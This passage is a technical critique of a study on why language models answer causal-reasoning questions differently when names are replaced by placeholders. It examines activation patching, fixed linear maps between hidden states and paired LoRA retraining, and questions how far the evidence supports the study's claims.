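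On the color task, the patch raised Qwen2.5-14B from 5 to 15 correct answers out of 20, and all 20 answers then matched those from the original view. The two views must have disagreed on at least 10 items before the patch, so the effect is large, though the sample is tiny. Agreement on all 20 items is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 83%. Yu calls these checks preliminary and reports no tests with states copied from other items for either task, so the checks don't show whether the copied state carried the object's position or color, or just the choice of an answer.

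## Can a fixed correction bring the two wordings into line, or does it take retraining?

Activation patching copies each item's state from the original wording, so it needs that wording as well, while a fixed correction would need only the placeholder wording. If renaming changed every decision-token state in the same way, researchers could estimate the change once and undo it in every later prompt without updating the model's weights. Yu tried this and found that it doesn't close the lexical gap on the causal benchmarks, but that retraining on both wordings closes it on CLadder.

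### A map from placeholder states to original ones

Yu recorded the decision-token states for both views of 500 CLadder items at depth 0.8 and fitted a map from the placeholder states to the original ones:

T(h) = h + C_k h + b

The vector b is the average difference between the two states and is the same for every item. The matrix C_k has rank k, so it computes k weighted sums of the state's components and adds a fixed vector in proportion to each. With k = 0, only b remains. Yu then ran the model on held-out placeholder prompts, replacing each decision-token state h with T(h) before running the remaining layers.

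Adding b alone changed neither the gap nor placeholder accuracy. Every rank Yu tried from 4 upward lowered placeholder accuracy. At rank 8 the results were:

| Model | CLadder gap (points) | CLadder placeholder accuracy | CRASS gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −10.5 → −9.0 | 53% → 52% | 21.5 → 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −1.5 → −0.5 | 53% → 52% | 32.0 → 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0 → 13.5 | 54% → 48% | 33.5 → 34.0 |
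| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.5 → 16.5 | 60% → 48% | 27.5 → 26.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.0 → 9.5 | 56% → 48% | 28.5 → 23.5 |

An accuracy of 48% is about what a model would get by guessing or by answering with the same word every time. Only Phi-3-mini clearly improved, and only on CRASS, where it got about ten more answers right.

Yu also tried other depths, four in all, and a small neural network with one hidden layer in place of the matrix. The best setting reduced the CLadder gap of Qwen2.5-7B from 8.0 to 5.0 points, a difference of six answers out of 200. For Qwen2.5-14B, the best setting left the gap at 4.5. On CRASS, the best settings reduced the gap from 33.5 to 31.0 for the 7B model and from 27.5 to 26.0 for the 14B model. Picking the best of many attempts overstates how well the method works, so even these small gains may be luck. One network at a middle depth raised the 14B model's CRASS gap to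 59.0.

### Why would a fixed push fail?

A constant offset pushes every item toward the same answer, but items on which the two views disagree may need pushes in opposite directions. This explanation is an inference, since Yu didn't test it. Suppose that the preference for "yes" over "no" is as follows:

| Item | Original view | Placeholder view | Push needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | +2 |
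| B | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The average push is zero, so adding it changes nothing. Any constant push strong enough to correct A leaves B wrong and may change other items that already agreed. The layers after depth 0.8 can turn the same offset into different pushes for different items, but there is no reason to expect a correction based on an average to push each item in the right direction.

Work on steering vectors, which researchers add to hidden states to change a model's behaviour, supports this explanation. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed these vectors for 36 kinds of behaviour in Llama2-7B-chat by averaging differences across examples. The vectors worked better when the differences for individual examples pointed the same way. They pushed the answer in the wrong direction for about a third of all examples,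 ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

The matrix C_k can push A and B in opposite directions only if some weighted sum of the placeholder state distinguishes them. The small neural network is more flexible, but its only input is that same state. If the state at depth 0.8 doesn't contain the answer the original view would produce, no map can recover it. Missing information at that position could therefore explain the maps' failure at least as easily as a misaligned read-out. Yu instead concludes that the misalignment differs from item to item, so the model has to relearn how to read each wording.

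The maps may also have failed because of overfitting. Like the variable-name probe, they have far more weights than there were items to fit, so they may have fitted chance features of the 500 items and added noise to new ones. This would explain why b was harmless while higher ranks did damage.

Yu also fitted the maps to reproduce the whole state rather than the answer. Eight directions could therefore capture most of the difference between two states by representing mainly the story, and miss the small part that determines whether the model answers "yes" or "no".

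### Partial success with renamed objects

Fixed maps did better on the BBH tasks. On the ordering task, a neural network reduced Qwen2.5-7B's gap from 9.0 to 1.0 points and raised placeholder accuracy from 64% to 73%. On the colored-objects task, the best maps reduced the gap from 20 to 5 points for the 7B model and from 50 to 20 for the 14B model. That task had only 20 questions, so these reductions amount to three and six answers.

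Yu treats this as a difference between causal and non-causal tasks, but one result in the same comparison makes that distinction less clear. The best map reduced Qwen2.5-7B's gap on CRASS from 41.1 to 29.0 points. Yu counts this as a failure, although the reduction is larger than on the ordering task. Yu also counts the 14B model's colored-objects result as a success, although it left a gap of 20 points. The CRASS percentages are consistent with a sample of 124 items, the number left after setting aside 150 of the benchmark's 274. The map was therefore probably fitted on CRASS itself, unlike the earlier maps, which were fitted on CLadder.

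One might expect fixed maps to work where the difference between wordings is simple. Yu measured its complexity by effective rank. If s_i is the share of the linear correction that lies along its i-th main direction, then

effective rank = 1 / Σ s_i²

The effective rank is 10 when ten directions have equal shares, and close to 1 when a single direction dominates. It was about 33 on CLadder, 44 on CRASS, 46 on the ordering task and 52 to 58 on colored objects. The correction was therefore simplest on CLadder, a task on which the maps failed.

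The successes and failures interleave by effective rank, as Yu describes, only because the comparison includes cases with no positive gap to close, such as the ordering task in Qwen2.5-14B. Without those cases, every success has a higher effective rank than every failure, the opposite of what we would expect if simplicity explained the successes. But the lowest success (45.8) is barely above the highest failure (44.0), and only four tasks remain, so Yu is right that effective rank doesn't explain where the maps work.

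### Fixed maps between different instructions

When the instruction changes and the content stays the same, fixed maps work much better. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave models the same texts or images under two prompts, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" They fitted maps between the last-token states under the two prompts, from a constant shift through rotation and scaling to affine and nonlinear maps. On held-out texts or images they measured

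share explained = 1 − |B − f(A)|² / |B − A|²

where A and B are the states under the two prompts and f is the map. Across six models and six datasets, the constant shift explained the largest share. Affine maps nearly restored the arrangement of states that the second prompt produces, and they also moved the models' replies closer to that prompt's task.

Some of their examples show the weakness of a constant shift. They asked an image model for the capital of France, then applied maps fitted toward the question "How many people are in this image?" With the constant shift, the model answered "two" for image after image. With an affine map, its counts varied with the image and, in five of seven examples, matched the count it gave when they copied in the true state.

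Cheng and Kriegeskorte also reworded the second prompt in three ways, fitted maps to the reworded prompts and scored those maps on states from the original. In Llama-3-8B, they explained the states almost as well as maps fitted on the original wording, except in the earliest layers. In the image model LLaVA-OneVision, this held mainly in deeper layers. The maps transferred only partially to other datasets. The test measured how well the maps predicted states, not whether the replies stayed the same.

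These results are consistent with Yu's. A new instruction is the same for every text, so much of its effect can be too. In CLadder, the instruction stays the same, but X2 stands for a husband in one item and something else in another. Any part of the difference that comes from a particular name must therefore vary across items.

A correction of the same form as Yu's has also worked on tables of data. Zeldes (2026), in *Closing the Context Gap*, studied models that read labeled rows as part of their input and predict the label of a new row. For each dataset, a linear map shifted the final-layer states of a model given only some of the rows toward those of the same model given all of them. At every reduced size tested, the map recovered a median of more than 34% of the lost performance for one model and more than 24% for another. A fixed map can supply part of what the missing rows would have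 shown because that information is largely common to the whole dataset, but it can't supply a fact that matters to only one question.

### What the retraining rewards

For an item with the correct answer y, the answer loss in paired training is

answer loss = −log P(y | original) − log P(y | placeholder)

With P₀ and P₁ for the answer probabilities in the two views, the consistency loss is the symmetric KL divergence:

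consistency loss = ½ KL(P₀ ‖ P₁) + ½ KL(P₁ ‖ P₀), where KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_a P(a) log(P(a) / Q(a))

Yu minimises the sum of the two, with equal weights. Suppose that the correct answer is "no". Using natural logarithms, three cases show how the terms differ:

| P(no), original | P(no), placeholder | Answer loss | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.43 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 4.61 | 0 |
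| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0 |

The consistency loss is zero whenever the views agree, even on a wrong answer, while the answer loss is small only when both views give the correct answer.

The weight update has a form similar to the fixed map. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and adds a low-rank correction:

new W = W + 2BA

A and B are thin matrices that limit the correction to rank 16, and 2 is Yu's scaling factor. This correction applies to the attention weights in every layer and at every position, so it can change what the decision token collects from the prompt. A map at depth 0.8 can only rework what the token has already collected. Retraining may therefore succeed where the map fails because it also changes the computation before the read-out.

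### Which part of the training closes the gap?

Yu separated the ingredients by training five versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each with a single random seed:

| Training | CLadder original | CLadder placeholder | CLadder gap | CRASS gap | e-CARE gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 54.5% | 8.0 | 34.0 | 23.0 |
| Original view only | 85.0% | 75.5% | 9.5 | 28.0 | 23.5 |
| Original view, dropout consistency | 96.5% | 78.0% | 18.5 | 25.5 | 22.0 |
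| Both views, no consistency term | 88.5% | 87.5% | 1.0 | 27.0 | 20.0 |
| Both views, consistency over all tokens | 93.0% | 92.5% | 0.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Both views, consistency over answers | 87.0% | 89.0% | −2.0 | 25.0 | 17.5 |

Training on both views without the consistency term reduced the CLadder gap from 8.0 to 1.0. Adding the term barely improved probe transfer and mainly lowered lens disagreement. Across all 274 CRASS items, the 7B model had a smaller gap without the term (18.2, against 23.4 with it), while the 14B model's gap was about the same (17.5 without the term and 16.4 with it).

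Dropout consistency (R-Drop) runs the original prompt twice while randomly switching off parts of the computation, and penalises differences between the two outputs. It widened the gap to 18.5 points. Yu takes this as proof that the second wording matters and that consistency in general doesn't help. This is convincing for the CLadder gap, but placeholder accuracy also rose by 23.5 points under this training. The gap widened only because original accuracy rose more, by 34 points.

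On CRASS, the evidence that training on the second wording helps is much weaker. Yu's full method reduced that gap by 9.0 points, and dropout consistency, which never shows the model a placeholder, reduced it by 8.5, a difference of one answer in 200. Training on the original view alone reduced it by 6.0.

Yu's loss covers only outputs, so the higher cosine between the two views is a by-product. Training could also reward agreement between hidden states directly. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared the two approaches as defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. Training for consistent outputs gave the stronger defence, while training for consistent hidden states hardly affected refusals of harmless requests.

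### Where the account fails its own tests

Several models failed the tests that Yu had set for a misaligned read-out. Each model's results before and after paired training were:

| Model | CLadder original | CLadder placeholder | CRASS gap | e-CARE gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% → 86.8% | 54.5% → 89.3% | 34.0 → 24.8 | 23.0 → 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.5% → 95.5% | 58.0% → 95.0% | 27.0 → 19.7 | 21.5 → 21.3 |
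| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.5% → 97.0% | 58.5% → 96.5% | 27.5 → 22.5 | 19.5 → 22.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% → 94.5% | 51.5% → 94.8% | 40.5 → 31.3 | 24.0 → 17.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | 58.5% → 55.0% | 54.0% → 55.0% | 30.0 → 29.0 | 20.5 → 18.5 |
| Mistral-7B, usual rate | 61.0% → 98.0% | 56.5% → 99.5% | 38.0 → 21.0 | 23.5 → 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B, low rate | 61.0% → 60.5% | 56.5% → 60.0% | 38.0 → 37.0 | 23.5 → 20.5 |

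Phi-3-mini's gap on CLadder closed mostly because its accuracy on the original view fell. Yu and Zhou had found the same pattern with prompting. In the smaller models, structured instructions and worked examples narrowed the gap mainly by lowering accuracy on the original view. When Yu trained Phi-3's feed-forward weights instead of its attention weights, accuracy on both views ended at 49%.

Phi-3 may not be a fair test of the account. At the usual learning rate, it began giving the same answer to everything by step 50, so Yu cut the rate to a twentieth of that and stopped at step 70. The standard schedule raises the rate gradually from zero over the first 50 steps. The model therefore received very little training, which could be why its cosine and lens disagreement didn't change.

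Qwen2.5-1.5B's gap went from −9.0, where it did better with placeholders, to 3.5. Its probe transfer fell and its lens disagreement barely changed. Qwen2.5-3B passed the internal tests, and Yu infers that the method has a minimum model size in this family, somewhere between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. But the 3B model had almost no gap to repair. Gemma-2-2B closed its gap but failed the lens test.

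Training at the usual learning rate closed Mistral-7B's gap but cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 52.5% to 16.0%. At the low learning rate, Yu chose step 150 because the gap was close to zero there. The gap had reached −7.0 by step 200, so the reported 0.5 was measured as the gap crossed zero and does not show a stable closure.

Yu responds to these failures by limiting the account to certain models and sizes, which is reasonable but leaves it with narrow support. The models that passed the probe and lens tests are all Qwen models. Yu also reports accuracy and patching evidence from Llama, but no probe or lens results.

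### How much of the CRASS and e-CARE gaps remains

Training on CLadder left most of the gap in place on both CRASS and e-CARE. On all 274 CRASS items, the gap fell from 35.0 to 23.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.4 to 16.8 for Qwen2.5-14B. On 1,000 e-CARE items, it fell only from 20.7 to 18.7 points for the 7B model and from 23.2 to 22.4 for the 14B model.

Yu also trained both models on CLadder, CRASS and e-CARE together. The CRASS gap fell to 5.5 points for both models, while the e-CARE gap remained at 16.5 and 14.0 points. The CRASS result is hard to interpret because Yu doesn't describe how the data was split. Testing used 200 of the 274 items, which leaves at most 74 for training unless the two sets overlap. The e-CARE result fits the idea that replacing every noun removes facts the question depends on, since training can teach a model the form of such questions but not which noun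 X1 replaced in a new one.

### A repaired read-out or a new skill?

Training raised accuracy in both views, with gains of 24 to 44 points across the 7B and 14B Qwen models and Llama. Most of this improvement can't come from aligning the placeholder view with the original view, because original accuracy was itself not far above guessing before training. For Qwen2.5-7B, alignment alone should have raised placeholder accuracy by 8 points, from 54.5% to 62.5%, and left original accuracy unchanged. Instead, placeholder accuracy rose by 34.8 points and original accuracy by 24.3.

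The ablation supports this. Training on the original view alone raised placeholder accuracy by 21 points, and adding the second view raised it by another 12. Most of the gain therefore came from learning to answer CLadder questions, whatever names they use. The other 12 points could come from a repaired read-out or from practice with prompts that contain symbols.

Some of what the models learned from that practice was specific to the symbols used. Yu tested the trained models on placeholders they hadn't seen in training, such as VAR_A. Qwen2.5-7B showed no gap, but Qwen2.5-14B scored 92.0% on the original view and 77.5% on the new placeholders. This 14.5-point gap was larger than the 8.5-point gap before training.

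The trained models may also have learned something other than causal reasoning. On 1,000 held-out items, the 7B and 14B models scored between 84% and 88% in the two views, close to the 87% that Clarke and colleagues got from a random forest using surface features.

Better answers after fine-tuning don't by themselves show that a model has gained a new ability. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish eliciting a behaviour that a model could already produce within a practical number of attempts from creating one that was out of reach. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions for a similar distinction. Counting attempts is of little use for yes/no answers, because random guessing usually produces the right one within a few tries. It would be more informative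 to test whether the model before fine-tuning could solve CLadder items by writing out its reasoning, since a correct calculation is much harder to produce by chance.

The CRASS results are somewhat better evidence of a change in how models handle placeholders. Qwen2.5-7B wasn't trained on CRASS, and its accuracy on the original view rose only 2.5 points, from 84.5% to 87.0%, while its placeholder accuracy rose from 50.5% to 62.2%. A general gain in skill should have raised accuracy on the original view too, although at 84.5% it had less room to improve. But training without any placeholders reduced the CRASS gap almost as much, so even this gain can't be attributed to aligning the two wordings.
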